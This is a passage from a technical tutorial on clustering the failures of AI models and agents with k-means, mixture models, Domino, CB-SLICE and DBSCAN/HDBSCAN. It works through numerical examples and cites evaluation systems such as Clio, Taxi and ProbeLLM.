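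If most of the variation in a set of descriptions comes from the task, extra centroids will mostly divide the descriptions by task. This probably happened in *The Collaboration Tax*, which ran a cosine version of k-means on its descriptions of failed conversations. Beyond 16 clusters, further splits only divided the task types more finely and revealed no new failure mechanisms.

k-means therefore suits compact, roundish groups that spread about equally in every direction. Failure modes have no particular reason to look like that, since some produce far more varied failures than others.

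### More clusters than causes

Asking for more clusters than there are causes can help with groups of unequal spread. These are the cheapest divisions of the artificial data for three values of *k*:

| *k* | Cuts | Cost | Cluster containing the rare failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.9 | 3,348 | 373 common, 100 rare |
| 3 | 4.1 and 8.1 | 1,597 | 169 common, 100 rare |
| 4 | 3.3, 6.7 and the gap after 10 | 834 | 100 rare |

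It takes four clusters for k-means to separate the rare failures from the common ones. The common group is now split into three clusters, and the last of these has its centroid at 8.3. The halfway point between 8.3 and 12 is just above 10, so the boundary falls in the gap between the two groups. Someone then has to merge the three common clusters, since they share one cause.

*Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) turns this into a method. On an example with one large and two small groups, k-means with three clusters fails to recover the groups. With six, it finds both small groups and splits the large one into four pure clusters, and a later stage merges the clusters that seem to belong together. Splitting a large group is often acceptable in failure analysis, because a person or a language model can recognise three clusters with the same cause by reading a few failures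 from each, while 100 rare failures hidden among 373 common ones are easy to miss.

### Failures that fit nowhere

K-means assigns every failure to a cluster. An unusual failure either joins the nearest cluster and shifts that cluster's centroid or, if it is far enough away, forms a cluster of its own.

David, Mulian and colleagues (2026) encountered the second case in *Semantic Feature Analysis*. Their method looks for ambiguities in an agent's instructions by comparing runs with different outcomes. In their worked example, an agent controls access to protected resources and is instructed to reject users who are "unauthorized and untrusted". This could mean users who meet either condition or only those who meet both. They asked the agent 100 times whether to admit Trudy, who is authorised but untrusted. The expected answer was no.

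Of these runs, 98 were usable. David and colleagues embedded the outputs of the workflow node where the agent gives its final answer, then ran k-means on them. They chose *k* by looking at how the k-means objective fell as they added clusters. One cluster contained 58 runs in which the agent applied the rule as "both", and another contained 37 refusals. The other three contained a single run each, and they treated these as negligible.

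That is reasonable for their purpose, because the two large groups already expose the ambiguity, and the corrected instructions raised the agent's accuracy in this example from 50% to 87%. It isn't reasonable for someone checking whether the agent is safe to use, because an event seen once in 98 runs could have a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.6% (a 95% confidence interval). At a rate of 1%, an agent that handles 10,000 requests a day would do the same thing 100 times a day. The three runs might be oddly worded refusals or cases in which the agent let Trudy in for a new reason. It isn't possible to tell which from their cluster sizes, but reading the three short answers would take a minute.

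The three single runs also took up three of the five centroids, because a distant item adds so much to the sum of squared distances that k-means minimises. With fewer clusters, some of these runs would have been merged into the large groups. David and colleagues' benchmark results compare their method with other ways of improving instructions. They are not evidence for this use of k-means, because those experiments took pass or fail labels from the benchmarks and did not cluster final answers.

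### A cheap overview

The strongest reason to use k-means is that it needs little compute. One round of Lloyd's algorithm takes roughly *n* × *k* × *d* multiplications for *n* items with *d* entries each and *k* clusters. For 100,000 items, 1,000 clusters and 768 entries per item, that is about 77 billion multiplications, which a modern computer can do in seconds.

Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use its assistant Claude, first uses a language model to summarise one aspect of each conversation, such as what the user asked for (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). It then embeds the summaries and groups them with k-means, sometimes into thousands of clusters. To name a cluster, a language model reads 50 summaries from inside it and the 50 nearest ones outside it, so that the name can distinguish the cluster from its neighbours.

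Clio then arranges the clusters into a hierarchy. It embeds their names and descriptions and uses k-means again, but only to form neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters, which fit into one prompt. A language model proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, removes duplicates, assigns every cluster to a category and renames the categories to match their new contents. The process repeats until few enough categories remain at the top. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, including $45 for the summaries.

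They chose k-means partly because conversations don't fall into separate groups. They describe the data as a continuous range of conversation types, in which k-means picks out neighbourhoods. The flat boundaries do less harm here because there are no natural gaps for them to miss. But without those gaps, a cluster's edges are somewhat arbitrary, so its exact size is weak evidence of how common a distinct behaviour is.

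To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 synthetic conversations from 20 known categories in 15 languages. Clio formed its clusters without seeing the categories, and a language model then assigned each cluster to one of the 20. This put 94% of the conversations in the right category, against 5% for random guessing. On a second set, with 18 categories of harmful requests, accuracy was 84%. They suspect it was lower because the model tends to avoid such material and because some of the categories overlap.

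This is an easier test than discovering the categories. Because the 20 categories were supplied, a topic could be scattered over dozens of clusters without lowering the score, as long as each cluster stayed within one topic. When Clio had to build its own categories, most were sensible, but it put many geopolitics questions under explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology. The test also concerns what people asked for, and a method that recovers topics may still miss causes of failure.

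Clustering by topic can be enough to find failures when errors follow topics. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged the conversations in each cluster with how concerning Claude rated them. Where the two differed, they found groups of likely classifier errors. The classifiers wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures and requests for help with résumés, perhaps because résumés contain so much personal information. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. An engineer could act on any of these errors. Clio is much weaker on rare events, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that it can't find an isolated case of extreme misuse.

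### Sorting new steps with old centroids

After k-means has run, assigning a new failure to a cluster takes one comparison with each centroid. If the centroids stay fixed, this week's counts for each cluster are comparable with last week's, which they might not be if the evaluator clustered everything again.

Taxi, a system for analysing agent runs, does this with single steps. In its simplest version, described by Dar (2026), in *Taxi*, k-means clusters the step embeddings, a language model names each cluster from a small sample, and every new step joins the cluster with the nearest centroid. Taxi can also sort steps by matching text patterns, or with a decision model, which chooses from a list of written definitions and returns probabilities without writing any text. Dar compares the costs as follows:

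| Method | Cost per step | After a change to the categories | Steps covered | Basis of a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Low, paid once | Cheap to update | All | Closeness |
| Text pattern | None | Cheap to update | Some | Wording |
| Decision model | Medium | Run the model again | All | Definition |
| Generative language model | High | Run the model again | All | Definition |

Dar gives no amounts of money and doesn't compare accuracy. Nearest-centroid sorting covers every step only because it forces each one into a cluster, so its full coverage is less of an advantage than it sounds.

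Dar reports five cases from production in which clusters of steps revealed a problem, most of them found with plain k-means. In one, many searches came back empty because a tool silently mishandled valid search patterns. The agents often worked around this and finished their tasks, so the problem did not show up in the success rate. In another, a cluster of nearly identical login errors came from a single revoked credential. These cases are anecdotes, and Dar gives no count of useless clusters or missed problems. They are also the kind of failure k-means should handle well, because one technical fault produces almost the same text each time.

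Results on a public benchmark were less direct. Four agents took 87,140 steps to judge whether 2,737 warnings from code-scanning software were real vulnerabilities. The k-means clusters divided these steps by what the code was about, such as database queries or redirects, and not by what the agent was doing. Dar used text patterns to group the steps by behaviour. Accuracy ranged from 24% to 88% depending on the subject, so the clusters still showed where the agents failed, though not why.

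In a more careful version of Taxi, a coding agent revises the k-means clusters before fixing the categories. It reads failures and ordinary steps from the centre and edge of each cluster, then splits clusters that mix activities and merges near-duplicates. Dar finds this version considerably more precise, though it can still miss nuances. Long steps remain difficult because they may contain large blocks of code unrelated to the behaviour of interest, and Taxi still needs extra work to handle multi-agent systems.

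Dar also warns that categories go out of date as agents change. A new kind of step still has a nearest centroid, so it is assigned to an old cluster and given that cluster's name. Suppose that, after the four-cluster division of the artificial data, a third cause starts producing failures at 20. All of them would join the rare cluster at 12, and its growing count would look like an old problem getting worse. An evaluator could detect the new failures by their distance from the centroid, since they are 8 away and the original members lie within 0.1. An evaluator who keeps old centroids should therefore track how far new items are from them, and cluster again when the distances grow.

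## Clusters as probability distributions: mixture models

K-means draws the boundary between two clusters halfway between their centroids, regardless of how many failures each cluster contains or how widely they are spread. A mixture model estimates the size and spread of each cluster and uses both when assigning failures to clusters.

The most common kind, the Gaussian mixture, describes the failures with *K* bell-shaped distributions, or components. Its density at a point *x* is

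*p*(*x*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ *N*(*x* | μₖ, *S*ₖ)

where *w*ₖ is the share of failures that come from component *k*, μₖ is the component's mean, and *S*ₖ is its covariance matrix, which gives its spread in every direction. If each failure is a single number, *S*ₖ is just the variance σ², and

*N*(*x* | μ, σ²) = exp(−(*x* − μ)² / 2σ²) ÷ (σ√(2π))

The model assumes that every failure came from exactly one component. That component is unobserved, so the model gives each failure a probability of belonging to each component.

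### Expectation-maximisation

Fitting the model means looking for the weights, means and covariances that give the observed failures the highest likelihood, which is the product of *p*(*x*) over all of them. The standard method is expectation-maximisation, or EM:

1. Choose starting values for the weights, means and covariances.
2. Compute the probability that failure *i* belongs to component *k*: *r*ᵢₖ = *w*ₖ *N*(*x*ᵢ | μₖ, *S*ₖ) ÷ Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *N*(*x*ᵢ | μⱼ, *S*ⱼ).
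3. Re-estimate each component, counting a failure with probability 0.7 as seven tenths of a failure. With *n*ₖ = Σᵢ *r*ᵢₖ, the new weight is *n*ₖ ÷ *n*, the new mean is Σᵢ *r*ᵢₖ *x*ᵢ ÷ *n*ₖ, and the new covariance is Σᵢ *r*ᵢₖ (*x*ᵢ − μₖ)(*x*ᵢ − μₖ)ᵀ ÷ *n*ₖ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood stops rising.

The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, but EM can stop at a poor solution, as Lloyd's algorithm can.

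K-means is a limiting case of this procedure. Suppose all components have the same weight and the same variance σ² in every direction, and a failure is at distance 1 from one mean and 1.2 from another. With σ = 1, its membership probabilities are 55% and 45%. With σ = 0.1, the nearer component gets practically 100%. As σ shrinks towards zero, step 2 becomes assigning every failure to its nearest centroid, and step 3 becomes moving each centroid to the average of the failures assigned to it. Using k-means therefore means assuming that all the groups are round and equally wide.

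### The rare group in the artificial data

In the artificial data, k-means with two clusters grouped many of the 900 common failures with the 100 rare ones, even when it started from the correct centroids, 5 and 12.

If both components share the average within-group variance of 7.5, giving the common component a weight of 0.9 and the rare one 0.1 moves the boundary from 8.5 to 10.85, which is in the gap between the groups. But the membership probabilities change slowly near the boundary. A common failure at 10 still has a 31% chance of belonging to the rare component, and a rare failure at 12 has only a 74% chance. The next round of EM therefore lowers the rare component's mean from 12 to about 11, and the following round lowers it further.

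Giving each component its own variance fixes this. The common group has a variance of 8.33 and the rare group 0.0033, so the rare component is the more probable one only between about 11.83 and 12.18. Every rare failure now belongs to it with a probability of at least 95%, while the probability for a common failure at 10 is almost zero. Another round of EM changes almost nothing.

The k-means clusters are a common starting point for EM, but a poor one for finding this solution. The second k-means cluster has a variance of 3.9, and the first round of EM raises it to about 4.6 when it should shrink. An evaluator should therefore run EM from several starting points, including some with narrow components, and compare the likelihoods.

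Separate variances also help with elongated groups. In the earlier example of two errors 1 apart, each spread across topics from 0 to 10, k-means grouped the failures by topic. Fitting a Gaussian mixture roughly amounts to choosing the grouping with the smaller product of variances, so it recovers the two errors as long as each one's standard deviation in the direction that separates them is below about 0.29.

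Membership probabilities have to add up to 1, so a mixture can confidently assign a new kind of failure to an existing component. If a third cause starts producing failures at 20, the fitted mixture assigns them to the common component with near certainty, because the rare component is narrow. The density *p*(*x*) is a better way to detect new kinds of failure, since it is over 100,000 times lower at 20 than at 10.

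A single Gaussian would make a much worse alarm. Fitted to all 1,000 failures, it has a mean of 5.7 and a variance of 11.9, and it gives a higher density to the empty gap at 11 than to the real failures at 12. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to fitting one Gaussian to embeddings from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, because rare but valid concepts then look abnormal. At a threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs, using a mixture instead reduced the share of abnormal inputs wrongly accepted from 67.8% to 48.0% on a standard image collection, and from 75.1% to 33.5% for rare concepts alone.

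### The price of a covariance matrix

A mixture model is easier to fit when each failure is a single number. In ProbeLLM, Huang and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, whose embeddings have 1,536 numbers by default. A cluster's covariance matrix holds one variance for each number in the embedding and one covariance for each pair, for a total of 1,536 × 1,537 ÷ 2 = 1,180,416 free parameters. That is usually far more than the number of failures. If a cluster has 100 failures, its estimated covariance matrix has zero spread in at least 1,437 of the 1,536 dimensions.

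There are several cheaper choices. The counts below are for 20 clusters and leave out the weights and means.

| Covariance | Free parameters | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Full, one per cluster | 23,608,320 | None |
| Full, shared by all clusters | 1,180,416 | All clusters have the same size and shape |
| Diagonal, one per cluster | 30,720 | Within a cluster, entries vary independently |
| One variance per cluster | 20 | Clusters are round |
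| Full, one per cluster, after reduction to 128 dimensions | 165,120 | Differences in the discarded dimensions are lost |

If all clusters share one covariance, the model loses the separate variances that isolated the rare group. A diagonal covariance for each cluster keeps them, but it can only describe stretching along the axes of the embedding, and there is no particular reason to expect a group of failures to line up with those axes.

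Reducing the number of dimensions first also has a drawback. The usual method, principal component analysis, keeps the directions in which the data vary most. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of how well language models grade mathematical reasoning, reports that the top ten directions held 62% of the variance in embeddings of language-model errors, against 56% for human errors. That is a lot for ten directions, but the remaining variance may be the part that matters. In the two-error example, topic has a variance of 8.33 and type of error only about 0.25, so reducing the data to one dimension would keep the topic and discard the type of error.

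### Collapse onto a few failures

A Gaussian component can also collapse onto a single failure. If its mean is exactly at that failure, the density there grows without limit as the component narrows, while the other components cover the rest of the data. Making the component ten times narrower in every direction multiplies the density at that failure by 10 in one dimension and by 10¹⁵³⁶ in 1,536 dimensions. The likelihood therefore has no maximum, and trying to maximize it favors a component that describes only one failure.

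The usual protection is to set a minimum variance. Some failures are almost identical, such as login errors from one revoked credential, so a tight component isn't necessarily a mistake. An evaluator has to read its members to find out. The likelihood alone also doesn't show how many components to use, so people use tools such as the Bayesian information criterion and Dirichlet process mixtures to decide.

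### Mixtures for unit-length vectors

Many evaluators scale embeddings to length 1 and compare them by cosine similarity. The embeddings then lie on the surface of a sphere, which a Gaussian doesn't describe well. Banerjee, Dhillon and colleagues (2005), in *Clustering on the Unit Hypersphere using von Mises-Fisher Distributions*, replace each Gaussian with a distribution made for that surface:

*f*(*x* | μ, κ) = *c*(κ) exp(κ μ·*x*)

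Here μ is the component's average direction, μ·*x* is the cosine similarity between that direction and the failure, κ is the concentration, and *c*(κ) makes the total probability 1. When κ = 0, the component covers the sphere evenly, and a larger κ concentrates it more tightly around μ. EM works as before, with a single concentration in place of the covariance matrix.

K-means with cosine similarity is a special case of this mixture, just as ordinary k-means is a special case of the Gaussian mixture. Banerjee and colleagues found that estimating a separate κ for each component gave better clusters than the cosine version of k-means. The advantage was clearest when clusters overlapped, differed greatly in size, or had few points relative to the number of dimensions. Failure data often have all three problems. A component can still collapse, because its distribution shrinks towards a point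 as κ grows.

Before fitting this mixture, Yu and colleagues subtract the mean and rescale the data so that every direction has the same variance, which is called whitening. In the two-error example, whitening would put topic and error on the same scale, and even k-means would then group by error. Whitening can also magnify directions that contain only noise.

High dimensions make the membership probabilities overconfident. Banerjee and colleagues estimate κ from *R*, the length of the average of a component's vectors:

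κ ≈ *R*(*d* − *R*²) ÷ (1 − *R*²)

With *d* = 1,536 and *R* = 0.5, κ is about 1,024. If two components have this κ and equal weights, and a failure's cosine similarity to one is 0.01 higher than to the other, the odds in favor of the closer component are e^10.2, or about 28,000 to 1. Yet a slight change of wording could make the other component the closer one. The calculation treats the entries of the embedding as nearly independent evidence, which they are not. A membership probability of 99.9% in a mixture of embeddings is therefore weak evidence that the failure is a clear case.

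### Domino's error-aware mixture

Nothing so far tells the mixture what went wrong, except through the text that the evaluator chose to embed. For classifiers, Eyuboglu and colleagues put the error into the model itself. Domino, their slice discovery method, fits a mixture to three things at once: the embedding *z* of an input, its true label *y* and the classifier's prediction *ŷ*. It maximises

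Σᵢ log Σⱼ *P*(*S*ⱼ) *P*(*z*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ) *P*(*y*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ)^γ *P*(*ŷ*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ)^γ

where *S*ⱼ means that the input belongs to slice *j*. Within a slice, the embedding follows a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance, and the label and prediction each have their own table of probabilities.

The exponent γ sets how much the error counts compared with the content. Suppose an X-ray's embedding is 50 times as probable under slice A as under slice B, but the classifier's prediction has a probability of 0.5 in A and 0.8 in B. If the slices are otherwise equal and γ is 1, the X-ray has a 3% probability of belonging to B. With γ = 10, the ratio of 1.6 between the predictions becomes 1.6¹⁰, or about 110, and the probability rises to 69%. Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10. They advise lowering it if the slices look incoherent and raising it if the classifier does well on them. They also considered adding the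 classifier's loss to the embedding as an extra dimension, but found that the other dimensions outweighed it.

Domino reduces embeddings with more than 256 dimensions to 128. It starts EM from the confusion matrix, the table that counts each combination of true and predicted label, because starting from k-means produced slices that mixed correct and incorrect predictions. After fitting 25 slices, it returns those with the largest difference between the label probabilities and the prediction probabilities. This rule can miss slices whose errors cancel out. If half a slice is cats classified as dogs and the other half is dogs classified as cats, the two sets of probabilities are identical even though every prediction is wrong.

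To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a trained classifier and at least one known slice on which it did badly. Of these, 984 used everyday images, 221 chest X-rays and 30 recordings of brain activity. They planted three types of slice:

- In a rare slice, a subclass makes up only 1% to 10% of its class.
- In a correlation slice, the label usually occurs together with something else, such as a chest drain, and the slice holds the exceptions.
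- In a noisy-label slice, up to 30% of a subclass has wrong labels.

Domino found 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On rare and noisy-label slices of everyday images, an average of 64% of the top ten examples in Domino's best-matching slice belonged to the planted slice. That was about twice the share for the next-best method, GEORGE, which clusters a compressed version of the embeddings within each class.

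On correlation slices, sorting the images by their cell in the confusion matrix did better than Domino's mixture. A classifier that relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs will mostly miss the cases without drains, so the cell for missed cases already contains much of the slice. But the cell doesn't show that drains are the reason, so someone would still have to look at the images. Eyuboglu and colleagues left tests with human users to later work.

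### CB-SLICE

Researchers still use Domino as a baseline for new slice discovery methods. One of these, *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), keeps the mixture model but changes its inputs. It works with concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-named concepts, such as "medium size" or "black bill", and then predict the label from those concepts alone.

CB-SLICE uses only inputs that the model got wrong. It changes each predicted concept in turn, measures how much the final prediction moves, and keeps the ten most influential concepts for each class. It then clusters the model's scores for these concepts with a Gaussian mixture with diagonal covariances. In place of Domino's label terms, CB-SLICE trains two small classifiers alongside the mixture to predict an input's true concepts and its predicted concepts from its membership probabilities alone. This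 training pushes inputs with the same concept mistake into the same slice.

Konforti and colleagues compared the methods on four image datasets with known groups of errors. In the table, the first number is the share of a slice's top ten examples that belong to the known group, and the second is the share of all examples in the slice that do.

| Dataset | k-means | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
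| Waterbirds | 0.09 / 0.03 | 0.62 / 0.24 | 0.83 / 0.76 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.12 / 0.13 | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.84 / 0.66 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.15 / 0.16 | 0.86 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.86 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 0.08 / 0.07 | 0.41 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.95 |

These are the results for models whose two stages were trained together. The differences are large, but the mixture explains only part of them. The other methods also had to cluster the correct predictions, and in Waterbirds the known groups make up only about 5% of the validation images. Konforti and colleagues suggest that clustering only errors explains much of CB-SLICE's advantage. They also gave CB-SLICE ten slices on Waterbirds and Domino four, and smaller slices tend to be purer. Better evidence that the mixture helps is that the two small classifiers lost up to about 10 percentage points of accuracy when a simple linear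 layer replaced it.

The concepts can also help find the cause of errors. In Waterbirds, the model correctly classified about 80% of the land birds pasted onto water backgrounds, so reliance on the background alone doesn't explain its errors on them. In one slice of errors, the model had wrongly predicted the concept "medium size", and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds. In other slices, the model predicted every important concept correctly, but the combination was rare in training, so the fault lay in the second stage and needs a different repair.

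CB-SLICE requires good concept labels and a trained concept bottleneck model. Waterbirds comes with 112 labelled bird features, but nobody has a comparable list of everything that can go wrong in an agent's run.

### Errors without class labels

Domino's formula can't be used unchanged on free text, because an agent's final report isn't one of a fixed set of predictions and often has no single correct answer to compare it with. Replacing the labels with "passed" and "failed" doesn't help if the evaluator clusters only failures, since every item then has the same label.

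One solution is to put the error into the embedded text, as Huang and colleagues do in ProbeLLM by joining each problem to a description of how the answer differs from the correct one. The mixture stays the same, but γ no longer controls how much the error counts. That now depends on the embedding model and on how long the problem is compared with the description. An evaluator could regain some control by embedding the two texts separately and giving each its own term in the likelihood. Agent runs also come with some categories that could replace *y* and *ŷ*, such as the tool that failed, the error code or the checker's reason.

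*FailureScope* (2026) instead uses the pattern of which models fail on a task, and reports that this is more useful for organising failures than the task's text. To check that the clusters weren't due to chance, it shuffled each model's results across tasks. This kept each model's pass rate but broke up the joint failures, and the clusters became much less distinct. However, shuffling also removes differences in difficulty between tasks. Two unrelated tasks that only the best models can solve will have the same pattern, so some clusters may reflect difficulty rather than a shared cause.

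### One uncertain cause or several causes

A 50/50 membership expresses uncertainty about which failure mode a run belongs to, not that the run is half of each. In the table of unsaved reports, run 1 stopped because the model had lost the instruction to save, and run 3 because the surrounding software cut it short. If a run's description records only that the agent stopped before saving, a mixture might give each cause a probability of 50%. Only one is the actual cause, and the software's log would show which. A run in which the agent both used the wrong exchange rate and forgot to save is a different case, because both errors occurred and no log would rule either out.

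*Statistical Models for Partial Membership* (Heller, Williamson and Ghahramani, 2008) distinguishes uncertain membership from partial membership. The distinction affects how many cases of each failure mode are counted. If 100 runs each have 50/50 membership in two failure modes, the mixture model estimates 50 cases of each. But if every run contains both errors, there are 100 cases of each.

A 50/50 membership alone doesn't show whether an item is an unusual member of one cluster or belongs partly to both. *Partial membership models for soft clustering of multivariate football player performance data* (Seri, Rocci and Murphy, 2024) gives the example of two clusters centred on 0 and 4, both with a variance of 1, and an observation at 2. If the clusters are equally common, an ordinary mixture model gives the observation a 50/50 membership and treats it as an unusual member of one or the other.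 In a partial membership model, an item can belong half to each cluster, and such items have their own distribution centred on 2, so the same observation is typical. Seri and colleagues use the model for footballers whose role is partly midfielder and partly striker.

Partial memberships add up to 1, so they can't represent a run with two complete errors. Heller and Ghahramani drop that restriction in *A Nonparametric Bayesian Approach to Modeling Overlapping Clusters* and let an item belong fully to several clusters, as the film *Scream* is both horror and comedy. This is closest to what an evaluator needs, but ten failure modes allow 2¹⁰ (1,024) combinations. The model also multiplies the clusters' densities, so an item in two clusters has to be plausible under each. The embedding of a text that describes two unrelated errors may not meet that condition.

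Mixed-membership models divide each item among several clusters. The best-known example is the topic model latent Dirichlet allocation, which gives each document its own proportions of topics and assumes that every word came from one of them. Such a model could assign some steps of an agent's run to a loop of edits and others to a misread error code. But the proportions measure how much of the run each pattern fills, so one fatal step in a run of 35 would make up only about 3%. Latent Dirichlet allocation also ignores word order, so it would ignore the order of the steps.

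Any mixed-membership model can be rewritten as an ordinary mixture with many more components, one for each combination (*Exponential Family Mixed Membership Models for Soft Clustering of Multivariate Data*, 2016). An ordinary mixture can therefore represent runs with two errors if every pair of errors has its own component. With ten failure modes, that means 45 extra components, and many pairs would occur too rarely to estimate their components.

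It is usually simpler to cluster separately diagnosed errors instead of whole runs, as Huang and colleagues do in ProbeAgent. If the diagnosis has separated the errors correctly, a 50/50 membership can only mean that the cause of one error is uncertain.

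## Clusters as dense regions: DBSCAN and HDBSCAN

Density-based methods find clusters as crowded regions, which can have any shape, whereas k-means and mixture models place each cluster around a centre.

The best-known method of this kind is DBSCAN, which Martin Ester, Hans-Peter Kriegel, Jörg Sander and Xiaowei Xu introduced in 1996. The evaluator chooses a radius, ε, and a minimum number of neighbours, minPts. Two failures are neighbours if they are at most ε apart, and each failure counts as its own neighbour. This gives three kinds of failure:

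- A core point has at least minPts neighbours.
- A border point has fewer than minPts neighbours, but at least one of them is a core point.
- A noise point has fewer than minPts neighbours, and none of them is a core point.

The algorithm builds one cluster at a time:

1. Find a core point that isn't in a cluster yet, and start a new cluster with it and all its neighbours.
2. Whenever the cluster gains a core point, add that point's neighbours too. Border points join the cluster but don't extend it.
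3. When the cluster stops growing, return to step 1.
4. When no core points are left, label the remaining failures as noise.

The evaluator doesn't have to tell DBSCAN how many clusters there are. The order of the data affects only border points within reach of two clusters. DBSCAN assigns each of these points to whichever cluster it builds first.

In the artificial data, neighbouring common failures are about 0.011 apart. With a radius of 0.5 and a minimum of 3, they are all core points, and their cluster spreads from 0 to 10, stopping there because the next failure is 1.9 away. The 100 rare failures form a second cluster, so DBSCAN recovers the groups of 900 and 100. Any radius between about 0.012 and 1.89 would give the same result. K-means needed four clusters to isolate the rare failures.

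DBSCAN can also find elongated groups. In the example of two errors 1 apart, each spread across topics from 0 to 10, k-means grouped the failures by topic. If each error has 100 failures, neighboring failures along each line are about 0.1 apart. DBSCAN with a radius of 0.5 links all the failures on each line and returns one cluster per error.

A new kind of failure doesn't have to join an existing cluster either. If a third cause starts producing failures at 20, the first two of those failures are noise points, and when another arrives, the three form a new cluster. K-means with fixed centroids and the fitted mixture both assigned such failures to an existing group.

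### Chains of similar failures

Now add four intermediate failures to the artificial data, at 10.4, 10.8, 11.2 and 11.6. The radius is still 0.5.

| Failure | Neighbours, counting itself | Core point if the minimum is 3? | Core point if the minimum is 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.4 | 11 | Yes | Yes |
| 10.8 | 3 | Yes | No |
| 11.2 | 3 | Yes | No |
| 11.6 | 102 | Yes | Yes |

With a minimum of 3, all four are core points. The common cluster extends to 10.4, then 10.8, and so on until it includes the rare failures, so DBSCAN returns a single cluster of 1,004. With a minimum of 4, the failures at 10.8 and 11.2 are only border points. Each joins the cluster on its own side but can't extend it further, because only core points can do that. DBSCAN therefore returns two clusters, with 902 and 102 members.

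This merging through intermediate items is called chaining. It happens because DBSCAN limits the length of each step but not the distance between a cluster's members. The merged cluster is 12.1 wide, over 24 times the radius.

A higher minimum makes chaining less likely, but a single new failure can still cause it. One at 11.0, for example, gives both 10.8 and 11.2 a fourth neighbour, and the groups merge again. If an evaluator keeps the same settings while failures accumulate, separate clusters may therefore merge even though the system's behaviour hasn't changed.

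Written descriptions of failures include many intermediate cases. For example, one agent never writes its report, another writes an empty one, another leaves out the total, and another gives the wrong total. Each failure is similar to the next, but the first and last need different repairs. A description that mentions two errors can also bridge the groups for those errors, since its embedding is likely to lie between them. If failures vary this gradually, there may be no sparse region where a density method could put a boundary.

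The same thing happens in any method that groups failures by following links between similar pairs. In ProbeAgent, Huang and colleagues found that following such links alone put 650 of 961 failures into one group.

### HDBSCAN and the choice of radius

A single radius can also fail when groups differ in density. Suppose one cause produces 51 failures from 0 to 10, spaced 0.2 apart. Two other causes each produce 51 failures spaced 0.002 apart, one from 11.9 to 12.0 and the other from 12.1 to 12.2. No radius finds all three groups, because DBSCAN needs a radius of at least 0.2 to connect the first group, and any radius of 0.1 or more merges the other two.

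HDBSCAN, by Ricardo Campello, Davoud Moulavi and Jörg Sander, considers every radius. The documentation of the hdbscan software library explains it in stages, which amount to the following:

1. Find each failure's core distance, the smallest radius at which it would be a core point.
2. Replace the distance *d*(*a*, *b*) between two failures with their mutual reachability distance, which is the largest of *d*(*a*, *b*), the core distance of *a* and the core distance of *b*.
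3. Start with all the failures linked together. Lower a threshold gradually and cut every link longer than the threshold, so that the failures separate into smaller and smaller groups. This produces a hierarchy.
4. Simplify the hierarchy using a minimum cluster size. If a group splits and one part is smaller than this, treat that part as failures dropping out of a cluster that continues. Count it as a real split only if both parts are large enough.
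5. Keep the clusters that persist over the widest range of densities, and label everything outside them as noise.

The mutual reachability distance lengthens the links in bridges between clusters but barely changes links inside dense groups. With a minimum of 4, the intermediate failure at 10.8 has a core distance of 0.8, the distance to its third-nearest neighbor. Its link to the failure at 11.2 is therefore 0.8 long, although the two are only 0.4 apart.

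Persistence uses λ = 1 ÷ distance, which rises as the threshold falls. A cluster's stability is

Σ (λₚ − λ_birth)

where the sum runs over its failures, λ_birth is the value at which the cluster split off, and λₚ is the value at which failure *p* dropped out or the cluster split again. Working up from the bottom of the hierarchy, HDBSCAN keeps a cluster if its stability is greater than the combined stability of the best clusters inside it. With a minimum of 3 neighbours and a minimum cluster size of 10, the three causes give these candidates:

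| Candidate cluster | Failures | Splits off at distance | Breaks up at distance | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread-out group | 51 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 223 |
| Both tight groups together | 102 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 966 |
| Each tight group | 51 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 24,490 |

The two tight groups have a combined stability of 48,980, compared with 966 for the cluster that contains both, so HDBSCAN keeps them separate. It also keeps the spread-out group, because it compares that group only with clusters inside it, and there are none.

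Cutting this hierarchy at a single distance gives the clusters that DBSCAN\* finds with that radius (*Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, 2017). DBSCAN\* is a version of DBSCAN that treats border points as noise (*A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection*, 2019). HDBSCAN can in effect cut at different distances in different parts of the data, which lets it handle clusters of different densities.

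It also handles the four intermediate failures, even with a minimum of 3. The two groups separate at a distance of 0.4. The common group then stays a single cluster down to about 0.011 and the rare group down to about 0.002, so each is far more stable than the cluster containing both.

HDBSCAN could not, however, separate the two groups if a dense bridge connected them. If about 170 intermediate failures filled the gap at the same spacing as the common failures, any distance threshold short enough to split the two groups would also break up the common group.

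Near-duplicates cause a different problem. Suppose the common group also contains two pockets of 20 almost identical failures, 0.0001 apart, such as login errors with the same wording. With a minimum cluster size of 20 or less, HDBSCAN keeps the pockets and labels the other 900 common failures as noise, because each pocket has a stability of about 188,000 and the whole group has only about 84,000. Removing near-duplicates first, or raising the minimum cluster size above 20, would prevent this. HDBSCAN doesn't need a radius, but its other settings can still change the result completely.

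### HDBSCAN in ProbeLLM

ProbeLLM, which Huang and colleagues released in February 2026, uses HDBSCAN to cluster failures of language models. It starts with questions from five existing benchmarks, and a language model then writes new ones. Macro search produces questions on topics that the search has neglected, while Micro search produces close variations on an earlier question. Web search and Python help to establish the correct answers.

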